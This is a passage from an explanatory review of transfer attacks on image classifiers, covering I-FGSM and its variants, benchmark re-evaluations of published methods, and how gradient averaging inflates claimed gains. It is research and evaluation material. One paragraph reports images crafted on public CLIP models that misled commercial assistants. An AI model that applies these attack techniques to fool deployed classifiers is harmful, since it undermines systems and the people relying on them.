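# Re-evaluations of transfer attacks on image classifiers under common protocols, and which claimed gains survived

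## What is a transfer attack, and what would count as an improvement?

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that an image classifier mislabels it, while a person still sees the same picture, perhaps with a little noise. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can easily make one by computing which changes increase its error most. In a transfer attack, the attacker has no copy, so they compute the changes on another model, the surrogate, and send the altered image to the model they want to fool, the victim. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted, which is much harder, if the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

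Researchers have published more than a hundred methods for making transfer attacks succeed more often, supported mostly by each paper's own comparison. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran these methods under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, and several did worse than older ones.

### Why an image made on one model fools another

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported both adversarial images and their transfer between networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would flip a network's label, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. In one test on handwritten digits, they altered images to fool a small network, and a second, smaller network misclassified 20.3% of them. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in the second network. Some of the altered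 images also fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of examples.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image can matter so much. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises each input with a positive weight by ε, and lowers each input with a negative weight by ε, increases the total by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the total can change a lot even though no single value changes by more than ε. Random noise changes the total much less because its effects mostly cancel out.

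That explains why one model is fragile, but transfer requires two models to be fragile in the same directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) proposes that image datasets contain brittle patterns, which predict the label well but which a small change can reverse. Models that learn from similar data pick up similar brittle patterns, whatever their architecture. This explanation is incomplete, since Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* that different architectures tend to draw very different boundaries between classes even when they are equally accurate. Transfer is therefore uneven. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), perturbations computed on ordinarily trained models are highly specific to the model they came from, though they can transfer easily between closely related models such as DenseNet-121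 and DenseNet-201.

Transfer attacks are a practical worry because they can work against systems that outsiders can neither inspect nor probe. Other attacks on closed systems send many trial images and observe the answers, which takes time and may expose the attacker. A transfer attack needs no trial images, so, as Zhao and colleagues note, the system's operator has no failed attempts to flag. In an early demonstration, *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed a photograph of a washing machine and altered versions of it, then pointed a phone's image-recognition app at the prints. The app recognised the original and mislabelled the altered versions, although the attack had not used the app's model.

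Transfer attacks also work on current commercial systems. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images computed on several public CLIP models, which match pictures with text, misled closed production models. Given an original and its altered version side by side, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking both said the two pictures showed different people. But not all the alterations were invisible, and one image contained a discernible figure and legible fragments of words.

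### The basic attack, one pixel at a time

Almost every method in this field is a modification of one simple procedure, the iterative fast gradient sign method, or I-FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a single large step (FGSM), and Kurakin and colleagues broke it into many small ones:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}$$

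Here x is the original image, x_t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label and f is the surrogate. L is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to the correct label, so the loss rises as that probability falls. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. Clip then keeps each pixel value within ε, the perturbation budget, of its original value and within the range that an image file can store.

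Take one pixel value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8/255. The value may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Let the step be 3/255, and let the gradient at this pixel be positive three times running:

| Step | Gradient at this pixel | Value before clipping | Value after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | 123 | 123 |
| 2 | +0.0004 | 126 | 126 |
| 3 | +0.3 | 129 | 128 |

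The gradient in the third step is 750 times the gradient in the second, but the step size is the same. A full step would take the pixel to 129, which is over budget, so it stops at 128. If the third gradient had been negative, the pixel would have gone back to 123. A pixel that started at 251 would stop at 255 on the second step because 255 is the maximum pixel value.

Real attacks take smaller steps. Wang and colleagues use ten steps of 1.6/255 under a budget of 16/255. These steps add up to exactly the budget, so a pixel reaches the edge of its allowed range only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step.

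Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same step but starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, according to the formula in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks. The method comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The distinction is loose in the transfer literature. Zhao and colleagues call their baseline PGD but define it without the random start, so a "PGD" row in one paper and an "I-FGSM" row in another may be the same attack.

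### Overfitting to the surrogate

The usual score is the success rate, the share of adversarial images that a model misclassifies. I-FGSM scores almost perfectly on the surrogate but badly on other models. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, using Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, as the surrogate. The last column of the table averages the success rates on three victims whose training included adversarial images to make them harder to fool.

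| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Hardened victims (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 9.0% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% | 6.0% |
| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% | 12.7% |

Of the attacks in the first two rows, the iterative one is far better on the surrogate and worse on every victim. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because the small greedy steps settle on a weakness that other models don't share. Zhao and colleagues compare it to a machine learning model that memorises its training examples and then fails on new ones. In a transfer attack, the image is what is fitted, the surrogate corresponds to the training data, and the victim to the test data.

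The gap remains on newer models. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Wang and colleagues measured I-FGSM success rates of 99.6% on the surrogate, 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on ViT. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another.

### Where the methods intervene

The update rule has only a few parts that anyone can change, and most of the literature sorts itself accordingly.

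| What changes | How | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient | The attack combines gradients from several steps or nearby points. | MI-FGSM adds each new gradient to a decaying total of the earlier ones. |
| The input | The attack computes the gradient on transformed versions of the image. | DI resizes the image at random and pads it with a border. |
| The loss | The attack disrupts features in the surrogate's intermediate layers instead of raising only the loss on its final label. | FIA estimates which features matter most for the object and suppresses those. |
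| The surrogate | The attacker retrains the model, or alters how gradients flow back through it. | SGM takes more of the gradient from the shortcuts between a network's layers. |
| The number of surrogates | The attack seeks one image that fools several models at once. | Dong and colleagues average the models' raw class scores. |
| The whole procedure | The attacker trains a second network, a generator, which then produces a perturbation in a single pass. | GAP trains its generator to make a fixed surrogate misclassify the output. |

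Only generator-based attacks don't use the step-by-step update when they attack. The other changes can be combined, and usually are. Wang and colleagues, for instance, run most methods from the other iterative families on top of MI-FGSM. That is sensible, but a new loss tested with momentum should then be compared with an old loss that also uses momentum. If it were compared with plain I-FGSM, any gain from momentum would be attributed to the new loss.

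The boundaries between the families are also less clear than the table suggests. Variance tuning (VT) averages gradients over noisy versions of the image. Zhao and colleagues classify it under input changes, while Wang and colleagues classify it under gradient changes. Both groups say a method should be compared with others in its family, so the classification determines which methods VT has to outperform.

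### What a claimed gain measures

The improvement in transfer that a paper reports is the difference between its method's success rate and that of a baseline its authors chose, on victims they also chose. In the table from Dong and colleagues, the gain from momentum varies with both choices, even though the attack and the surrogate stay the same. On the three ordinary victims, momentum gains 24.5 points on average over I-FGSM and 17.6 over one-step FGSM, which transfers better than I-FGSM. On the hardened victims, it gains 6.7 points over I-FGSM and 3.7 over FGSM.

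Momentum comes out ahead in every version, so the choices affect only the size of its gain, but they could determine whether a method with a smaller lead shows any gain at all. To show a real improvement, a method should be compared with the best earlier method of the same kind, on victims that don't all resemble the surrogate, with both methods properly tuned and allowed the same computation. Published comparisons have often not met these conditions.

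Weak baselines are the simplest problem. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the original evaluations of 23 methods and found that none included more than eleven attacks, and three included only one. A method can look state of the art simply because its closest competitor is missing from the comparison.

A method may also achieve a higher success rate because it uses more computation. Several recent attacks average the gradients of many altered copies of the image at every step, and the papers introducing them compared them with older attacks that used a single copy. Zhao and colleagues reversed one such result by giving the older attack the same number of copies.

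The measured success of an attack also depends on the choice of victim models. For years most papers tested only on convolutional networks, which share some biases. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) re-tested 12 methods on 18 models of four types and found that the ranking of the methods changed and that no adversarial image fooled all the models. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), which introduced the benchmark TA-Bench, also studies the choice of surrogates and victims in its own right.

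Untuned competing methods are harder for a reader to spot. Attacks on intermediate features require choosing a layer, and Zhao and colleagues found that a middle layer works best while the last one does much worse. They also found that momentum methods converge within ten steps, whereas they gave most other iterative methods fifty. Limiting every method to ten steps therefore favours those that converge quickly, even though the limit is the same for all.

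Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare, because researchers count successes differently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that counts only images that had already fooled the surrogate. The usual success rate counts all images, sometimes including ones the victim would have misclassified without an attack. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the vision transformer misclassified 5.3% of the images before any attack, so up to a quarter of PGD's 21.2% success rate there may be ordinary error. Some papers also test images with fractional pixel values, such as 121.6, which ordinary image files can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving each image in a standard format before testing it.

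Even with the same budget, two attacks can differ in how visible they are. The budget limits how much any pixel can change, but not how many pixels change by the full amount. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks with PGD at the same ε, and almost all of them altered the images more visibly. PGD scored 28.1 on peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image fidelity, and the momentum attack scored 24.9, which means its mean squared change was roughly twice as large. A likely reason is that momentum keeps each pixel moving in one direction, so more pixels end at the edge of their range, while plain I-FGSM lets many of them drift back. Some of momentum's advantage may therefore come from using more of the same budget.

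## Who re-ran the published attacks, and under what rules?

Since 2019, several groups have re-run published transfer attacks under common rules. Each group's rules depended on what it distrusted in the original papers. For instance, one group tested more victim models because it distrusted the original choice, and another built a stronger baseline.

### ARES

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, focused mainly on defences, meaning classifiers hardened against attack. Most defences had been tested against only a few attacks, usually at a single perturbation budget. The study showed that results at one budget may not hold at another. Of two hardened models for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, one held up better under small budgets and the other under large ones. Dong and colleagues therefore plotted victim accuracy against the budget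 and against the number of attack steps.

They ran the experiments on their own software platform, now known as ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety). *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) presents a successor, ARES-Bench, and also tests how models handle natural changes in images.

The ARES study covers 15 attacks and 16 models, but it tests transfer with only four of the attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, momentum (MI) and DI. Momentum and DI transferred better than the two older attacks on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but not on CIFAR-10. For example, one hardened CIFAR-10 model was 70.2% accurate under I-FGSM, 70.4% under momentum and 70.0% under DI.

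Dong and colleagues suggest that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate more on ImageNet because the images are larger, which gives the newer methods more overfitting to correct. That may be right, but the surrogates also differed, with an ordinary ResNet-152 used for ImageNet and hardened models for CIFAR-10. In any case, ARES provides evidence about two transfer methods and has little bearing on the hundred that followed.

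### TransferAttackEval and its audit of earlier papers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test of recent transfer attacks in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, covering 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images. They released the code as TransferAttackEval. The final version of the study, published in the first 2026 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, adds a vision transformer and two harder victims: PubDef, a model trained to resist transfer attacks, and Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. The test images are still those that the original four convolutional networks classified correctly, so the transformer gets some of them wrong before any attack.

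Zhao and colleagues also audited the papers that introduced the 23 attacks. By their count, the median paper tested four attacks. They judged only about half of the papers' comparisons fair.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, find that half of the existing studies share a fault they call "New+Old vs. Old". These studies add a new technique to an existing attack and show that the pair beats the existing attack alone. Suppose the old attack fools a victim model 50% of the time, the new technique alone 45%, and the two together 60%. A paper can truthfully report a gain of ten points without showing that the new technique is weaker than the old one. For example, the TI paper never directly compares TI with the slightly older DI. TI shifts the image by a few pixels and DI resizes and pads it, but both make the attack less dependent on where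 things are in the image.

The other fault is the unequal number of copies mentioned earlier. It put DI and TI at a disadvantage in the papers that introduced SI, VT and Admix, three later attacks that alter the image.

The figure of one half depends on what Zhao and colleagues count as fair, and their wording changed between versions. They wrote in 2023 that half of the studies had the "New+Old" problem, and in the final version that half of the comparisons are fair. The figure also covers only the papers behind the 23 attacks they selected. An unfair comparison doesn't show whether a method is better or worse than its rivals, which is a good reason to run the comparison again.

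### Comparing attacks within a family

Zhao and colleagues sort the attacks into five of the families described earlier, leaving out attacks that use several surrogates. They reduce each attack to its core technique and compare it only with others in the same family. For example, if the original paper combined a new image transformation with momentum, they remove the momentum.

Within each family, they varied the settings that matter most and then fixed one value for everyone:

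| Family | Setting they varied | Value they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (momentum methods) | Number of steps | 10, since more can reduce transfer |
| Input | Steps, and copies per step | 50 steps, 5 copies |
| Loss (intermediate features) | Steps, and the layer under attack | 50 steps, a middle layer |
| Surrogate | Number of steps | 50 |
| Generator | Budget during the generator's training | 10/255 |

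Five copies is a compromise, because every image-transformation attack improved with more copies but each copy requires another gradient computation. The less important settings kept their usual values.

They also checked how much the results vary from run to run, which none of the original papers had done. Over five runs on 1,000 images each, 16 attacks gave identical results because they involve no randomness. For the other seven, the standard deviation was at most 1.3 percentage points. A one-point lead between two randomised attacks could easily be luck, yet papers in this field report such leads as progress.

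A stripped-down attack may differ from the version its inventors recommend. Admix blends a little of another picture into the image, and its original form also rescales the pixel values, which is the SI technique. Zhao and colleagues test the blending alone. If it does badly, blending is a poor technique by itself, but the full Admix attack may still work well.

A ranking of techniques tested alone may not hold when an attacker combines them. Zhao and colleagues repeated some comparisons after adding a technique from another family, either DI or momentum, and found the ranking largely unchanged. This is reassuring, but the test is fairly mild because it adds only one technique at a time.

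### TA-Bench and the strong common back-end

Two studies in 2023, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* by Yu and colleagues and another by Li, Guo, Zuo and Chen, objected to the narrow range of victim models in earlier tests. Li and colleagues also objected that many papers had tested their method only on top of plain I-FGSM, so nobody knew whether a few standard image transformations would have brought the same benefit with less computation.

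*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* presents TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 methods. The paper first searches for the best combination of transformations and optimiser. The winning combination adds random noise, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. It then serves as the common back-end for testing methods that alter the loss, alter backpropagation or retrain the surrogate. The paper also tests these methods on plain I-FGSM, so readers can see how much of each gain remains with the stronger back-end.

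TA-Bench also compares "New+Old vs. Old", but its Old is about as strong as the researchers could make it. It therefore tests whether a new method adds anything to an attack that already uses the standard tricks, while TransferAttackEval tests whether the method should replace a similar older one. A method could pass one test and fail the other.

For three of the methods that average many gradients at every step, Li and colleagues also built simpler baseline attacks that used the same transformations and the same number of gradient computations.

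They tuned each method separately for each surrogate, using 500 images separate from the 5,000 test images, so that no method would lose merely because its default settings suited another network. But they tuned against the same ten models they attacked in their main results, which a real attacker couldn't do, so they also tested the attacks on 15 other models. The conclusions held, except that a different combination of method and surrogate performed best.

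TA-Bench is also stricter about preprocessing. A deployed classifier usually resizes and crops its input first, but many earlier papers fed the adversarial image in directly. Li and colleagues restored each victim's official preprocessing and kept it hidden from the attacker. This raised average victim accuracy on I-FGSM images generated with ResNet-50 from 86.16% to 87.79%. The effect is small, but many papers don't report how they preprocessed the images.

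### AAA, and its best and worst versions

With ten surrogates and nine victims for each, one attack produces 90 numbers. Li and colleagues summarise them in two steps. Let acc(s, v) be the accuracy of victim v on adversarial images from surrogate s. The average accuracy, AA, is the mean over the victims for one surrogate. The average of these averages, AAA, is the mean over surrogates:

$$\mathrm{AA}(s) = \frac{1}{|V_s|}\sum_{v \in V_s} \mathrm{acc}(s,v), \qquad \mathrm{AAA} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{AA}(s)$$

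S is the set of surrogates, and V_s is the set of victims for surrogate s, excluding s itself. The best average accuracy (BAA) is the lowest AA across surrogates, and the worst (WAA) is the highest. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view, so lower is better for all of these metrics.

Here is an invented example with three models, each serving in turn as the surrogate:

| Surrogate | Accuracy of victim A | Accuracy of victim B | Accuracy of victim C | AA |
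|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 50% | – | 70% | 60% |
| C | 85% | 95% | – | 90% |

The AAA is (30 + 60 + 90) / 3 = 60%, the BAA is 30% and the WAA is 90%. In the real benchmark, the strong back-end alone has an AAA of 42.42%, a BAA of 32.74% (with the vision transformer ViT-B as the surrogate) and a WAA of 58.62% (with Inception-v3).

Li and colleagues report accuracy instead of success rate because it makes adding new victim models easier. Success rate should be measured on images that every victim classifies correctly before the attack, so each new victim could change the set of images. Their current test images meet that condition, so an AAA of 42.42% means an average success rate of 57.58%.

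AAA counts every surrogate equally, so it favors attacks that work from any surrogate. An attacker needs only one good surrogate, and for that purpose BAA may be the better guide. The two measures can differ widely, as they do for LinBP, which treats part of the surrogate as linear when it computes gradients. With ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, LinBP on the strong back-end reduced average victim accuracy to 18.81%, compared with 33.64% for the back-end alone. With EfficientNetV2-M, it left accuracy at 90.10%, compared with 52.98% for the back-end alone.

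Some methods have no AAA. SGM needs a network with shortcuts between its layers, which VGG-19 lacks, and two other methods work mainly on transformers. Li and colleagues tested retrained surrogates only with ResNet-50. A fair comparison for all of these uses the back-end's results on the same surrogates rather than its overall AAA.

### BlackboxBench and the larger collections

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) built the broader *BlackboxBench* to compare 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks (which send trial images to the victim model) in one place. Earlier papers had tested these methods on different models and datasets, and against few competitors, so it was unclear how serious the threat was or how much progress had been made.

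Of the 14,950 evaluations, 13,332 concern transfer. The ImageNet part uses five surrogate models and 17 victim models, three of which were adversarially trained. The CIFAR-10 part is smaller. Each attack runs in four versions, untargeted and targeted, under two measures of perturbation size. The usual limit applies to each pixel value separately, and the other applies to the perturbation as a whole.

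Zheng and colleagues break every iterative attack into the same blocks: transform the image, compute the gradient, choose a direction and take a step. A new method replaces one block and keeps the rest, so two attacks should differ only in their central idea. The blocks also make attacks easy to combine, and the team tested 98 pairs.

Zheng and colleagues report a clear upward trend in performance over seven years, while TransferAttackEval finds that DI, from 2019, beats its successors. These results are compatible because a few strong new attacks can raise the trend even if many others add nothing. Zheng and colleagues also find that DI outperforms some later methods, and their collection includes newer attacks that TransferAttackEval lacks, such as SIA, their strongest untargeted attack.

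Three more projects followed. TAA-Bench (2024) is a smaller framework with ten attacks. TransferBench (Brau and colleagues, 2025) tests whether attacks that combine several surrogates in elaborate ways beat those that combine them simply. The largest is Wang and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark, based on their toolkit TransferAttack. They had reviewed hundreds of papers and found no agreed standard for choosing baselines. The benchmark groups attacks into six families, including attacks on several surrogates at once, which TransferAttackEval leaves out.

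### An average that includes the surrogate

Wang and colleagues end each row of their results for gradient-based attacks with an "Average" over 13 models, including ResNet-50, the surrogate. Success on the surrogate isn't transfer, and nearly every iterative attack scores close to 100% there, so the last column below excludes ResNet-50 from the average.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Published average | Average over the other 12 models |
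|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 30.3% | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| I-FGS²M | 99.8% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| VA-I-FGSM | 99.4% | 32.3% | 26.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 38.3% | 33.1% |

The correction reverses two comparisons with FGSM, the single-step attack from 2014. I-FGS²M, which takes larger steps where the gradient is larger, and VA-I-FGSM, which lets the image exceed the perturbation budget during the attack, both beat FGSM in the published column but lose to it on the models the attacker doesn't have. The correction will rarely change the order of attacks that all fool the surrogate almost every time, though the published column makes the differences between them look slightly smaller than they are.

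The same average includes an adversarially trained victim model, on which the three attacks score almost the same (40.0% for FGSM, 39.7% for I-FGSM and 40.6% for momentum). The model would probably have misclassified most of the images counted here without any attack.

### The protocols side by side

The table gives the ImageNet settings for untargeted attacks.

| | ARES | TransferAttackEval | TA-Bench | TransferAttack benchmark |
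|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attacks | 4 | 23 | More than 30 | More than 100, including targeted ones |
| Surrogates | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 in the full comparison, other convolutional networks in some tests | 10, each in turn | ResNet-50 by default |
| Victims | 8 models, 7 with defences | 4 models, 9 general defences, PubDef and Google Cloud Vision | The 9 other models, then 15 more | 7 models and 5 defences |
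| Images | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Budget ε | A range of values | 16/255, with some results at 8/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Iterations | A range of values | 10 for momentum methods, 50 for other iterative attacks | 100 | 10 |
| Copies per step | 1 | 5 for image transformations | 1, except in matched comparisons | Depends on the attack |
| Back-end | None | None | Plain I-FGSM, then the strong back-end | Momentum for most families |
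| Tuning | Same settings against every victim | Main settings chosen for each family | Each method tuned on 500 separate images | Settings fixed for each attack |
| Main score | Curves of victim accuracy | Success rate on each victim | AAA, BAA and WAA | Success rate, and an average that includes the surrogate |

These differences matter even for the baseline attack. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues report a 72.7% success rate on VGG-19, while Wang and colleagues report 36.5% on the similar VGG-16. Zhao's group used fifty steps and Wang's used ten, which may account for much of the gap. A success rate from one benchmark therefore can't serve as the baseline for a method tested in another.

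The number of images limits how precisely an attack's success rate can be measured. If an attack succeeds about half the time, the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.7 with 5,000. Comparing two attacks on the same images is usually more precise than these figures suggest, because a hard image is hard for both attacks. Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 images, each with one image per ImageNet class, and concluded that a set of this kind gives reliable results.

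### Toolkits and fair re-runs

Toolkits such as Torchattacks and two older libraries, CleverHans and Foolbox, give researchers working code for old attacks. A toolkit doesn't by itself make a comparison fair, because whoever runs the code still chooses the victim models, the number of steps and the number of copies. Li and colleagues note that such collections contain few transfer attacks, most of them outdated.

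TransferAttackEval is mainly a study, although its code is public. ARES, TA-Bench, BlackboxBench and TransferAttack each provide code that others can extend and report a large experiment run with it. Their rules are not equally strict. Wang and colleagues fix the images, the budget and the number of steps, but not the number of gradients that an attack may compute at each step. So their results for gradient-based attacks compare variance tuning, which computes many gradients per step, with momentum, which computes one.

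Even in shared code, the same name can refer to different attacks or different versions of one attack. The original TI attack smooths a single gradient to avoid computing one for every shifted image. Li and colleagues shift the image itself because they found that this works better, so their TI is stronger than the original. In TA-Bench, PI-FGSM is a momentum attack that looks ahead along the previous gradient, while in the TransferAttack benchmark it is an unrelated attack that spreads excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels.

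Many of the researchers who re-ran the attacks had also invented some of them. Li and colleagues find that the best way to retrain a surrogate is MoreBayesian, a method the same four researchers had published earlier that year. Wang is an inventor of VT, Admix and SIA. None of the 23 attacks in TransferAttackEval comes from the people who ran it, which makes it the most independent of the large studies. The others have, however, published results unfavorable to their own methods. Three of the four researchers behind TA-Bench invented LinBP, which did worse than no method on several surrogates once they added the strong back-end. Dong, who had introduced momentum to transfer attacks, reported in the ARES study that it brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.

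## How much of the reported gain comes from computing more gradients?

Attacks that average gradients over altered copies of the image often compute 20 or more gradients per step, while I-FGSM computes one. Averaging tends to improve transfer regardless of how the copies are altered, so an attack that averages gradients can beat an older one even if its distinctive idea contributes nothing.

### Why averaging helps

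I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel whose gradient is tiny and unreliable moves as far as any other, quite possibly in the wrong direction. An attacker can check how reliable the sign is by computing the gradient again on slightly altered copies of the image, for example with random noise added, and seeing at which pixels the sign flips. Attackers hope that a direction that stays the same across the copies depends less on quirks of the surrogate and so works on other models too.

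A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is s plus noise, where s is the same in every copy and the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Averaging N copies leaves s unchanged and reduces the noise to σ/√N. If the noise is normally distributed and independent between copies, the chance that the average has the same sign as s is

$$P(\text{correct sign}) = \Phi\left(\frac{|s|}{\sigma}\sqrt{N}\right)$$

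where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table uses an invented signal-to-noise ratio, |s|/σ, of 0.25. Its last column gives the expected movement in the shared direction after ten steps of 1.6/255, assuming that s stays the same throughout. The budget allows at most 16/255.

| Copies (N) | Noise in the average | Chance of the correct sign | Expected movement after ten steps |
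|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ | 60% | 3.2/255 |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 71% | 6.8/255 |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 87% | 11.8/255 |

With 20 copies, the pixel moves almost four times as far in the shared direction as with one, under the same budget.

The independence assumption overstates the benefit of averaging, because all the copies come from one picture and pass through one network. If the noise in any two copies has a correlation of 0.2, 20 copies give the correct sign about 70% of the time, and no number of copies can raise that above 71%, which five independent copies would achieve. The normality assumption matters less when N is large, though a few copies with enormous gradients could still dominate the average. Averaging also can't remove a quirk of the surrogate that appears in every copy, so the kind of alteration matters as well as the number of copies.

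Experiments show that more copies help, as Zhao and colleagues found for image transformations. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested four attacks that sample around the image, and all four improved greatly as the number of samples per step rose to 15.

### Three methods with other explanations

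Variance tuning (VT) comes from Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*. Write g(x) for the gradient at image x. At step t, VT adds a correction to the current gradient g(x_t), based on the previous image:

$$v_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_{t-1} + r_i) - g(x_{t-1})$$

Each r_i is random noise of up to 1.5 times the perturbation budget. Wang and He call v the "gradient variance", although it is the difference between an average gradient and a single one. They argue that the correction stabilises the update direction and helps the attack escape poor local optima, and they compare it to variance reduction in neural network training.

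The corrected gradient, g(x_t) + v_t, equals the average gradient over the noisy copies plus the difference between two single gradients, g(x_t) − g(x_{t−1}). If the gradient hardly changes between steps, the corrected gradient is close to that average. In the TransferAttack benchmark, Wang and colleagues write the correction at the current image instead of the previous one, so the single gradients cancel and only the average is left.

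Wang and He used 20 noisy copies, so VT computes 21 gradients per step and 210 over ten steps. Their main baselines were two momentum attacks that compute one gradient per step. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding VT to momentum raised the average success rate on three other ordinary networks from 40.6% to 66.7%, using 21 times as many gradients.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, describe a 2018 attack that already averaged over noisy copies. Their own method, interaction reduction (IR), is based on a theory of how the pixels of a perturbation work together. Two altered pixels have a positive interaction if they do more damage together than the sum of what each does alone. An altered edge, for example, may fool the surrogate only if most of its pixels are present. Wang, Ren and colleagues argue that such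 coordinated patterns are overfitted to the surrogate, so perturbations with larger interactions should transfer worse. They found this negative correlation in tests between ResNets and DenseNets.

IR therefore penalises the average interaction while it builds the perturbation. Computing every pair would be hopeless, but the average has a simpler form:

$$\text{average interaction} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(b_i - a_i)$$

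Here n is the number of units in the perturbation. The attack's effect is the surrogate's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one. Unit i raises this difference by a_i when applied alone and by b_i when added to all the other units. To estimate this average, the attack has to run the surrogate on images with parts of the perturbation missing, so in effect it also averages gradients over altered copies.

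TAIG, which Huang and Kong proposed in 2022, uses integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. The technique adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often black, to the real image. The points on a straight path from black are darker copies of the image, so TAIG also averages gradients over altered copies. According to Li and colleagues, TAIG adds random noise as well.

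### The same computation without the theory

TA-Bench's matched baselines average gradients as the original methods do, but leave out each method's distinctive formula. The baseline for VT averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the one for IR drops random patches of the perturbation, and the one for TAIG scales the image and adds noise.

All three baselines beat the methods they were built to match, reducing average victim accuracy (AAA) further. The result was the same when Li and colleagues limited the perturbation's overall size instead of the change to each pixel. They published the comparison as a plot without the underlying numbers, so the margins are unclear. They conclude that the image alterations and the averaging may explain most of the effect.

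The formula for VT suggests a possible reason. Its extra term, g(x_t) − g(x_{t−1}), is the difference between two single gradients, neither of which is averaged. If these gradients differ a lot from one step to the next, the term brings back some of the noise that averaging over the 20 copies removed.

Another TA-Bench result suggests that noise without averaging helps little. Adding noise to I-FGSM, with one noisy copy per step, lowered AAA only from 91.58% to 89.32%.

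TransferAttackEval gives an example with exact numbers. Zhao and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with images made on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Copies per step | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DI (random resizing and padding) | 1 | 65.38% |
| VT | 20 | 68.62% |
| DI | 20 | 76.46% |

VT beats the one-copy version of DI by 3.2 points and loses to the 20-copy version by 7.8. This comparison uses a single pair of models, but the TransferAttack benchmark shows a similar pattern over 12 models other than the surrogate. DI averaged 45.6% there and VT 48.8%, while DEM, which averages DI over several resizing factors, reached 65.5%. DEM also changes the range of sizes, so averaging may not explain its whole lead.

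In the matched test, an attacker who drops patches and averages the gradients gains nothing by also penalising interactions, at least with the form of penalty that Li and colleagues tested. These results don't refute the interaction theory. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that averaging over noisy copies tends to reduce interactions, so averaging may help for the reason they give. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), a follow-up, extends the argument to twelve methods.

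Computing more gradients doesn't guarantee a good score. In the TransferAttack benchmark, IR averaged 33.3% on the 12 models and TAIG averaged 29.0%, while momentum with one gradient per step averaged 33.1%.

### What recent attacks spend and what they get for it

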